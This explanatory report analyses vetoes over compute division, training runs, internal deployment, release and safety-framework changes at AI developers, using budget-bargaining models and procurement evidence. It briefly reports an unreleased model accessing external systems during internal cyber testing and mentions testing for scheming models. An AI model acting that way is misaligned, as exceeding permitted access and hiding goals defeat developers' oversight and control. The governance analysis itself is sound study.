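# Board and Officer Vetoes over Compute and Model Release at AI Developers

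## What an AI developer allocates, and who decides

A veto over compute or model release lets a board of directors, a committee or a single officer at an AI developer stop a decision that its executives have proposed, such as starting a large training run, moving chips between projects or offering a new model to customers. The developers covered here build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to create and run these models. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or total operations performed.

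The reason to give a board or officer a veto is a conflict of interest. The executives who allocate a developer's compute also sponsor their own projects, which use the same chips as safety research. An executive who wants a model finished by spring has a motive to take chips from the people testing it and to hurry the tests. A veto held by someone else might prevent this, depending on what exactly the developer allocates and who allocates it now.

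### What developers use compute for

The best-known use of compute is the training run, which runs continuously to create or improve a model. These runs have become very large. OpenAI launched its model Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it came from OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip).

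Developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that the company spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Their estimates were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than computing operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or wait. Even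 so, a veto that covered only final runs would not have applied to most of these three companies' spending on R&D compute.

Safety research also needs chips, because staff run models to look for dangerous capabilities, test safeguards and study how to make a model behave as its developer intends. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, such as when engineers have it write code, whether or not the company ever releases the model. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference.

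Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and spending, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and about $2 billion on compute for inference in 2024. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. By 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

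Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, is a better source for the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in that period, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use together took at least $5.93 billion.

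None of these breakdowns has a line for safety research. Brockman told Stratechery that a great deal of the compute behind Astra went into safety and alignment, but he gave no number. OpenAI once pledged 20% of its compute to such work, but outsiders cannot tell from the published figures what share it gets today.

### Why a chip given to one use comes from another

A developer can't use the same chip to train a model and serve customers at the same time. It can buy more chips, but it has to order them long in advance. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the filing. Until new capacity arrives, a developer's total compute is more or less fixed, with little to spare. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. At a June 2026 conference, Brockman said he did not expect the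 world ever to have enough compute to satisfy all the demand, as reported in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

Scarce compute also makes release decisions harder for outsiders to interpret, because a company that withholds a model for safety looks much the same as one that lacks the compute to serve it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners and warned that the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI then suggested in a memo to its own investors, described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, that a shortage of compute may have influenced the decision. OpenAI is a competitor and wanted to impress those investors, so its claim proves nothing about Anthropic.

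A developer cannot freely switch all its chips between running models and research. Some of the chips that run its models are in the data centres of cloud partners, which sell access to those models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may have no operational control over this capacity and so cannot move it to research. Anthropic also uses four kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and engineers cannot always move a job from one kind to another without rewriting part of the software.

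### An example with 100,000 chips

A hypothetical developer has 100,000 identical chips and can move any of them to any use. Half serve customers. Another 30,000 go to the flagship project, a new model sponsored by the chief executive, for its experiments, training data and final training run. Staff who use models internally do so on their own project's chips.

| Use | Chips | What a loss of 5,000 chips would take from it |
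|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | 10% |
| Chief executive's flagship project | 30,000 | 17% |
| Other research | 15,000 | 33% |
| Safety research | 5,000 | 100% |

The last column shows why safety research is vulnerable to cuts. If the flagship project needs 5,000 more chips, the company can get them by slowing its service to customers a little or by closing safety research altogether. Customers will notice the slower service and complain, while nobody outside the company will notice the loss of safety research for some time.

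The example is similar in size to OpenAI at the end of 2023, when Epoch AI estimated that the company had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip). Two years later it had about 1.7 million. The even split between customers and research matches Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI in 2025. The split within the research half is made up.

### Who divides the chips today

According to Brockman's public account, OpenAI allocates compute at three levels. The top executives split it between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips between jobs day by day. In the invented company, the top executives would give research 50,000 chips, and the heads of research would give 5,000 of those to safety. A director who reviewed only the split between research and products would therefore never see how many chips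 safety gets, which is the number that matters most for safety. None of the three levels is a board body, although OpenAI's board has a safety committee.

In the autumn 2025 a16z podcast *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company almost always puts research ahead of products when chips run short. He allowed for exceptions, such as when a new feature spreads so fast that research temporarily loses some GPUs. Both accounts come from executives describing their own conduct, and neither man offered figures that an outsider could check.

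Job titles can mislead an evaluator about who allocates compute. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its compute and data-centre operations. The job covers how many chips OpenAI has and on what terms. Deciding which project gets them is separate, so an evaluator who interviews only the head of compute may be talking to the wrong person.

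Anthropic has published less about its procedure. Its prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. An investor can therefore learn from the filing how much compute went to customers, but not who could have changed that allocation.

At Google and Meta, the parent company decides how many chips the AI laboratory gets. It assigns only part of its stock to the people building its most advanced models, and the rest goes to other AI applications or to outside customers who rent capacity. Epoch AI could not establish the proportions, so its range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its range for Meta's laboratory is 0.6 million to 1.6 million. A veto holder inside either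 laboratory could act only on the chips that the parent had already assigned to it.

Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, and it also ran licensed OpenAI models for its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's reported spending excludes Microsoft's own use of the models. If so, an OpenAI officer who could veto all of OpenAI's compute spending would still have had no say over much of the computing done with OpenAI's models.

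### Competition for compute at OpenAI

The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report of February 2026, draws on ten current and former employees to describe the same process from the researchers' side. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, had often been refused credits in recent months or given too few to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's newest model outperformed OpenAI's on independent tests.

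Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Altman's rule protects research from products, whereas the staff complained about which research got the chips. A company can put research first and still give most lines of research too little compute. Chen's claim of a "majority" for long-term research is harder to interpret. If R&D of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, long-term research could have had a majority only if nearly all R&D counts as long-term or the split had shifted by the time he spoke. Neither he nor the staff gave numbers.

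OpenAI continued to narrow its work. DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that by April 2026 the company had dropped several "side quests", including Sora, in favour of coding tools it could sell to businesses. Brockman later told Stratechery that the company had to cut projects because it was so short of compute.

### When a project counts as favoured

A favoured project is one that, because of who sponsors it, gets more compute or an easier review than its merits explain. A project isn't favoured if it has too many chips only because somebody misjudged its prospects, or if it has a powerful sponsor but deserves everything it gets. Executives presumably back the work they think most promising, so their projects would tend to have more chips than the rest even in a perfectly fair company.

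Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. According to people close to him, the leadership turned down his appeals for more compute and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026. The Irish Times also reports that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design more promising. Making such judgements is part of a chief scientist's job. But an executive protecting a favourite would give the same explanation, and probably believe it, so the explanation does not rule out favouritism.

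Sora is evidence on the other side, because public support from the chief executive did not save it. Altman defended it on the a16z podcast as useful to OpenAI's long-term research, though he said it would not take a large fraction of the company's compute. Within months, its team felt short of resources and OpenAI cancelled it.

In the invented company, the flagship project's 30,000 chips are not evidence of anything by themselves. There would be some evidence if another team had proposed work of equal promise and cost and received 3,000 chips, or if reviewers gave the flagship model four days of safety testing but gave other models of similar ability four weeks. For the chip comparison, the evaluator would still need to know who judged the two proposals equally promising.

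### Advice, delay, approval and veto

Companies use words such as "oversight" and "sign-off" for powers of quite different strength. Suppose the chief executive of the invented company proposes moving 4,000 of the 5,000 chips assigned to safety to the flagship project for six weeks, and the head of safety objects.

A head of safety with the power to advise has the right to raise an objection before the chief executive moves the chips. The chief executive must hear the objection but may then move the chips anyway.

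A power to delay holds the transfer for a fixed time, say 14 days, after which it goes ahead. Its effect depends on the flagship project's schedule. A two-week delay may have the same effect as a refusal if the project needs the chips by Friday to meet a launch date. When the schedule is looser, the delay gives the safety team two more weeks to finish what it can.

Under an approval power, a decision has no effect until a named person or body consents. A decision to move the 4,000 chips away from safety research would therefore leave them there while the holder of the power is considering it, is on holiday, or has not received the papers.

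A veto, in the strict sense, is the power to stop others' proposals but not to replace them. A proposal goes ahead as scheduled unless the veto holder acts. Veto holders can't stop a proposal they never hear about, so the people making it have a reason to keep it quiet or split it into small pieces.

Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when the holder does nothing, and the better choice depends on how often the decision comes up. A flagship training run starts a few times a year, so a company can wait for a signature. The small team that shifts chips between jobs acts every day. If each move needed approval, research would stall or the holder would start signing without reading. A veto therefore suits these daily decisions better, provided the holder can see the moves in time to block them.

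## Deciding which choices need consent

Whoever sets up a veto has to specify which decisions it covers. Executives can get around a list that is too short by reaching the same result through an unlisted decision, while a list that is too long delays research as staff wait for approval. The five main candidates are the periodic division of compute, single large training runs, internal deployment, release, and changes to the safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides.

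### The division of compute

The periodic division of chips belongs on the list because it determines how many safety research has. In the invented company with 100,000 chips, a director could veto every large training run and every release and still be unable to stop the chief executive from moving 4,000 of safety's 5,000 chips to the flagship project. The project could use them for experiments that never become a large run or a product. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, most R&D compute spending went to work other than final training runs.

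Asking for consent causes little delay if the company allocates its chips once a quarter and keeps the previous allocation in place during the review. New chips are the exception because they have no previous allocation. If 10,000 new chips sit idle during a two-week review, the company loses 3.36 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 336 hours). It can avoid most of that loss by using the chips for short jobs that are easy to stop.

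If consent is given quarterly, the company also needs a rule for transfers between reviews. It could require consent once the chips moved out of safety work in a quarter total more than a tenth of safety's allocation. The limit has to apply to the total because the chief executive could otherwise move the 4,000 chips without consent in eight lots of 500.

### Large training runs

A large training run is easy to add to the list of choices that need consent, because it is rare and has a start date. The argument for including it is that a model can do damage before its release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)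 while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needed stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

Anthropic's experience gives an idea of how much time a delay loses. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A two-week review should therefore set a project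 back by less than two weeks, provided the chips can be used for other work in the meantime.

The conditions attached to consent may be a greater burden than the wait for it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%. If the same overhead applied to all the chips in the invented company's flagship project, the project would need 6,000 more, which is more than safety research has in total. Before consenting, the veto holder should settle who would give up those chips.

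Consent at the start of a run also doesn't cover what the model learns later in the run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that followed this proposal would have to renew its consent during the run. OpenAI was still writing the framework for the documentation, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. Safety cases are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

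### Release and internal deployment

Most people would put release first on the list of decisions that need consent. The harm from a bad release falls on outsiders, and a developer that lets anyone download a model can't take it back. A developer that delays a release loses revenue and perhaps a lead over competitors, but companies sometimes accept this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

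Developers update their models often, so the list of choices that need consent has to separate new models from small changes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes they could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. This keeps the number of reviews down but lets the developer decide which changes are small.

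A veto over release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model, which may go on for months before release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them and that some may never be released. A developer has a strong reason to use its best model for its own research, because the model may help it build the next one sooner.

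Requiring consent for every internal use would greatly slow research, since researchers try out new versions all the time. The company could instead require consent when a model first leaves its test environment, and again when it gets significant new powers, such as permission to change the company's code.

### Changes to the safety framework

Executives who can rewrite the safety framework on their own can also remove the need for consent. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), two of them revised the threshold for considering AI research automated, which had proved hard to apply. Such revisions may be honest improvements, but they still change when the company has to do more.

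At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. At Google DeepMind, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but they may not have the power to refuse them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, has its own update and approval process.

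Waiting for consent to change a framework usually does little harm, because the old framework stays in force. The delay is a problem when the old framework has become too weak. OpenAI seems to have thought this about its own framework when it began rewriting it in August 2026. A board could let stricter rules take effect at once and require consent only when executives want to loosen them.

Many revisions make a policy stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic's July version added a requirement that the company disclose each redaction in its public risk reports. It also lowered the requirement for sharing the unredacted report internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Someone other than the executives who proposed such a revision should decide whether it is stricter or looser overall.

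### Size, capability and access as triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes consent necessary. For a training run, the simplest trigger is size. Engineers know roughly how big a run will be before it starts, and an evaluator can check the figure against the logs afterwards. If each of the 30,000 chips in the invented company's flagship project performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the project would take about 96 days to reach a limit of 10^26 operations.

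The same limit could be written as 69 million chip-hours, but it would then allow larger training runs with every new generation of hardware. With chips twice as fast, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would still be within the limit. Operations are therefore the better unit for a training run, though a count of chips is enough for dividing up the existing stock.

Size is a poor guide to danger, however, because better methods let engineers build a more capable model with the same compute. Anthropic (2024) tried to allow for this by requiring a full assessment if a model's results on risk-related tests corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra operations. Six months of accumulated improvements to a model also triggered an assessment. The company had previously used three months, but found that this encouraged frequent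 tests at the expense of thorough ones. Its current policy has neither trigger.

Capability triggers follow the danger more closely. Staff test a model for a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and consent becomes necessary when the model reaches a set level. But staff need a working model to test, and by then the company has already spent much of the compute. The result also depends on how hard the testers try and who interprets it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, so an executive who favours a project can dispute the result.

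A measure that engineers can read while a model is still training would give earlier warning. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes an OpenAI proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of several capability thresholds. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI accepts that measuring a model's intelligence doesn't guarantee that people can control it, so a veto holder could at most use perplexity to decide when to look more closely.

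An access trigger applies when someone gives a model more freedom, regardless of its size or test results. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research in a sealed test environment, practical use by employees, and availability to people outside the company. Someone has to grant the permissions for each stage, which leaves a record. But access can grow in steps too small to look like a new stage, such as from ten engineers to a thousand or from reading files to changing them, so the list should name the permissions that matter.

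The company has to start with size when deciding whether a training run needs consent, because it knows little else in advance. For internal deployment and release, it can consider both capability and access, so a model with modest test results but wide permissions still gets a review.

### What current frameworks require

OpenAI's published rules are based on capability and access. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At "Critical" capability, it also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

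Since then, OpenAI has added a safety review before a model moves from one stage of access to the next. It says the advisory group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the resulting decisions, wording that gives neither a right to be consulted.

Anthropic ties approval more to a regular schedule. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. When they approve it, they also decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the decision to go ahead depends in major part on a "marginal risk analysis", which argues that the company's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

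Whether Anthropic needs its board's consent therefore depends on how the executives argue their case. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and so presumably judges whether the argument played a "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid needing the board's consent could base their case on a different argument.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model within 30 days of recognising the risk, when staff are already using the model. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on a review process before internal deployment.

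Google DeepMind's framework sets capability levels, and a model that has reached one may be deployed externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. "High-risk" internal deployment needs the same finding when the risks come from automated AI research or from models that undermine human control. Further development needs adequate security but not this review. The framework doesn't name the governance function, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls its governance section thin.

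| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | No rule | Officer oversees "sufficient resources" for the policy | No rule |
| Training run | Safeguards needed at Critical | Chief executive and officer approve development plans | Adequate security needed above set levels |
| Internal deployment | Safety review before this stage | Review process; published analysis of much riskier models | Review if high-risk and above certain levels |
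| Release | Leadership decides, with advice | Chief executive and officer approve deployment plans | Review above set levels |
| Framework changes | Update and approval process | Board approves | Governance bodies review |

None of the three frameworks requires consent for dividing compute, so the chief executive of the invented company could adopt any of them and still take the 4,000 chips. The closest provision requires Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the resources for carrying out the policy, but it specifies no amount of compute and gives the officer no stated power to block a transfer. An earlier version of the policy specified 1% of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, but Anthropic replaced that figure with more general requirements in October 2024.

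### Apollo Research's proposal for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues wanted companies to create a team and an oversight board for internal deployment. Both would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions to use a model internally and to enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on which employees may use which models. Before using a model internally, the company would also test it for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

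The team could handle routine requests every day, and the board could require its consent only for the few that give a powerful model substantial new access.

The report calls its proposal a first prototype and acknowledges that outsiders know very little about how companies deploy models internally. Without knowing how many internal deployment decisions a developer makes each month, nobody can tell whether a board that meets quarterly could handle them. The board would also depend on the team for information, and members from the company's management might want a quick approval as much as the project's sponsor does.

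### Splitting a run to stay below a limit

Suppose the invented company requires consent for any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The flagship team plans three runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each. Run A trains a model, run B continues training from the saved copy, and run C continues from the result of B. Training the finished model takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations in total, nearly three times the limit, but none of the runs needs consent.

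The team may have a good technical reason for splitting a training run, since engineers often stop a run, change the data and start again. A split plan therefore doesn't prove that anyone wanted to avoid the veto.

Public procurement has the same problem, because many governments require open competition only for contracts above a certain value. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid if a contract's expected value was below a limit. They found that after the reform, contracts clustered just below the limit, and that these contracts were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

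Ferenc Szucs found similar behaviour in Hungary, where a reform exempted contracts below a certain value from open auctions. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, he reported that public bodies set contract values to stay below the limit. When they had more freedom to choose, they paid higher prices and picked less productive firms.

The choice of supplier is the most relevant part of this evidence. Officials who only wanted to avoid paperwork would have had little reason to choose different suppliers. At an AI developer, an evaluator could similarly check whether the runs just below the limit belong mostly to projects with powerful sponsors. The comparison is imperfect, because an official who favours a firm may be taking bribes, while an executive who favours a project may simply believe in it.

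### Counting linked runs and sampling small ones

The obvious remedy is to count linked runs together. Run B would then need consent before it starts, because it would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. But links are hard to define. If every model counts together with the one it came from, even a tiny correction to a model needs consent once the original has passed the limit. The company can avoid this by seeking new consent only after, say, another 10^25 operations.

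Models can also be linked without sharing a saved copy. A team could use the model from run A to write training material for an entirely new model, which would gain some of the first model's abilities. To catch this, the company would also have to count the compute spent producing the material and record which models were trained on it.

Random sampling doesn't require a definition of when runs are linked. If the veto holder reviews a random one in five runs below the limit, the chance of reviewing at least one of the three runs is about 49% (1 − 0.8^3). The holder could also have the right to review any run that looks suspicious. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer similar discretion to order a full assessment when neither numerical trigger applied.

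Both methods need a complete list of runs, and every run the holder picks has to wait for review. An evaluator also cannot rely on statistics to reveal runs clustered below the limit. The procurement researchers had thousands of contracts to compare, but a developer may start fewer than a dozen very large runs in a year. With so few, three runs at 90% of the limit could easily be a coincidence, and the evaluator would have to read the plans to learn whether they belong together.

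## What a veto can and cannot change in a budget

When a board refuses a plan for dividing compute, the company's rules determine the allocation until someone proposes a plan that the board accepts. If that allocation is worse than the plan, the board has little reason to refuse. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in public budgets for decades, because voters, governors and presidents can often turn down spending that others propose.

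### Romer and Rosenthal's model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a model that a lot of later work starts from. They had in mind American school districts where an official proposes a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If residents reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount.

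Each resident has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. Residents vote for any proposal at least as good for them as the reversion point. The official works out which budgets at least half the residents would accept and proposes the one that suits the official best. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that this was the largest.

In this model, the official can get a larger budget when the reversion point is lower. Parents who must choose between an expensive budget and closed schools will vote for the expensive budget. If they can fall back on last year's budget, and it was about right, they will vote no. Once the reversion point is as high as the middle voter's favourite level, the official can't get any increase. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of residents may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking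 them, because a refusal then no longer leaves the schools with nothing.

### An example with safety compute

At an AI developer, by contrast, the executive who makes the proposal would often want less compute for safety research than the board does. Suppose the executive wants safety to have 4% of compute and the board wants 12%. Each prefers shares closer to its own favourite and dislikes being a point above it as much as being a point below it. The executive proposes a share, and the board can accept or refuse it.

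Suppose the reversion point is 5%, the share of chips that safety already has in the invented company. The board prefers 12% and will accept any share at least as close to that as 5% is, which means anything from 5% to 19%. The executive prefers 4%, so it proposes 5%, the closest share the board will accept. Even with a veto, the board gets less than half the share it wants.

With a reversion point of 2%, the board accepts anything from 2% to 22%, so the executive gets its preferred 4%. With a reversion point of 12%, the board's own preferred share, the board rejects any other share. If the reversion point is *r*, the lowest share the board accepts is 12 − |12 − *r*|, and the final share is that or 4%, whichever is higher.

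| Reversion point | Shares the board accepts | Result if the executive proposes | Result if the board proposes and the executive has the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% to 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% to 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 12% | 12% only | 12% | 12% |
| 16% | 8% to 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 20% | 4% to 20% | 4% | 12% |

The last two rows show that a very high reversion point can fail to protect a board that wants a lot of safety research. A reversion point of 20% is as far above the board's favourite as 4% is below it, so the board has no reason to refuse 4%. This result depends on Romer and Rosenthal's rule that an indifferent voter says yes. Without that rule, the executive would have to offer slightly more than 4%.

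A veto also can't create an allocation that nobody proposes. If the reversion point is 5%, safety stays at 5% however many plans the board refuses. Letting the board write the proposals wouldn't help if the executive could veto them, since the executive prefers 5% to anything higher. Any reversion point from 4% to 12% stays in force, because one side objects to every change. To get 12%, the board must be able to set the share itself or change the reversion point, for example by reserving a share for safety in advance.

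### Choosing the reversion point

The reversion point therefore matters as much as the veto, and Oregon's school budgets offer some evidence of this outside the model. Oregon once based each district's reversion point on a figure from 1916, increased by 6% a year. Some districts had a high reversion point for historical reasons, while others had a reversion point of zero and had to go to the voters each year.

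In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net", under which a district that lost a vote could spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, compared budgets before and after the change and found that it sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low reversion point. The evidence comes from one state, and the safety net lasted only until 1990, but a company that rewrote its own reversion rule would be making a similar change.

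Last quarter's allocation is a sensible reversion point for compute if safety already has a reasonable share. Under some procedures the reversion point is zero, perhaps unintentionally. If safety researchers must reapply for chips every quarter, as OpenAI's researchers reportedly apply for computing credits, a refusal or a deadlock leaves them with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar criticism of zero-base budgeting, in which agencies justify their whole budget from scratch. They expected it to strengthen agencies whose work most legislators would never want to stop.

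The company should also express the reversion point as a share of compute. Suppose the invented company doubles its stock to 200,000 chips and its rule still guarantees safety 5,000 chips. The reversion point falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the executive can now get 4%. If the company's stock grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a fixed 5,000 chips would fall from 5% to 0.3% of the stock in two years.

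Some companies might prefer a reversion point that hurts everyone, such as a halt to all research until the board and the executive agree. But a halt pressures the board as well as the executive, and a board that fears losing the company's lead may accept a bad plan to restart research. Freezing only the project whose sponsor wants more chips would put most of the pressure on that sponsor.

### Uncertainty and repeated bargaining

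In the 1978 model, the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept. An executive who is less sure may offer more to avoid a refusal. Suppose the reversion point is 16% and the executive thinks the board is equally likely to want 12% or 13%. A board that wants 12% would accept 8%, but a board that wants 13% would refuse anything below 10%. If the executive proposes 8%, there is an even chance that the board refuses and the result is 16%. Either board would accept 10%, and proposing it leaves the executive closer to 4% on average. A board that wants 12% therefore gets 10% instead of 8% if it does not reveal its preference.

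Uncertainty can also work against the board. The executive usually knows more than the directors about what safety research could do with its chips, and may persuade them that 4% is plenty. The board would then consent because it no longer wanted a larger share.

Romer and Rosenthal also left out repeated bargaining, though *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, published the following year, considered a sequence of elections. Repetition matters when each decision becomes the reversion point for the next. Suppose the board lets safety's share fall from 5% to 3% for one quarter so that the flagship project can meet its launch date. If the next reversion point is last quarter's allocation, a veto would now leave safety at 3%, so the executive can propose 4% and win. The company can prevent this by giving each temporary cut an end date, after which the old share returns automatically.

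A board that votes by majority has a further problem if the executive can make one proposal after another. Suppose that at another company, three directors each look after one use of compute. The executive wants all 30,000 chips for a flagship project and needs two votes for each proposal.

| | Safety | Long-term research | Customers | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
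| After the first vote | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| After the second vote | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 17,000 |
| After the third vote | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 27,000 |

Two directors gain from each proposal and vote for it, yet all three end up with far fewer chips than they started with. The directors look only at the next vote, but looking further ahead may not be enough to protect them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modelled voters who look ahead, facing a proposer who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. In their model, the proposer always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the initial reversion point, provided there are enough possible policies to choose from. Dividing a fixed amount meets that condition.

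A single officer responsible for safety would have stopped this sequence at the first vote, and so would a rule requiring all three directors to agree. A company could also allow only one proposal per quarter, which would at least slow the executive down.

Repeated dealings can help a veto holder too. A board that must also consent to the flagship's training run could refuse until the executive proposes 12% for safety, which the board can't get through its veto over the budget. The threat works only if the executive believes the board would hold up the flagship, which the board may want almost as much as the executive does.

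### Package vetoes and item vetoes

A compute plan divides chips among many uses. A board with a package veto must accept or refuse the whole plan, while a board with an item veto can strike single items and approve the rest.

A package veto favours whoever puts the package together, because the board must accept or reject all of it. Suppose the board and the executive of the invented company both want to raise customers' share of the chips from 50% to 60%. The board also wants to raise safety's share from 5% to 12%, and it cares equally about a point of either. The executive proposes a package that gives customers 60% but cuts safety to 4%. Rejecting it would leave the board 17 points short of what it wants (10 for customers and 7 for safety), while accepting it would leave the board 8 points short, so the board accepts and safety loses 1,000 chips. With an item veto, the board could have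 kept the increase for customers and struck the cut to safety.

Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, argued that the main effect of an item veto is to leave the two sides where they would have been if they had bargained over each issue separately. To see how often this would matter, he simulated negotiations between a governor and a legislature with randomly drawn preferences. When a bill combined two unrelated issues, an item veto left the governor better off than a package veto in about half the trials, and with three issues, in about three-quarters. Across all the two-issue trials, the governor's average gain from bargaining was 38% larger with an item veto than with a package veto.

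Brown got similar results when he replaced random preferences with the estimated positions of members of Congress. He warned that models like his may fit budgets less well than other laws, because a failure to agree on a budget can shut the government down.

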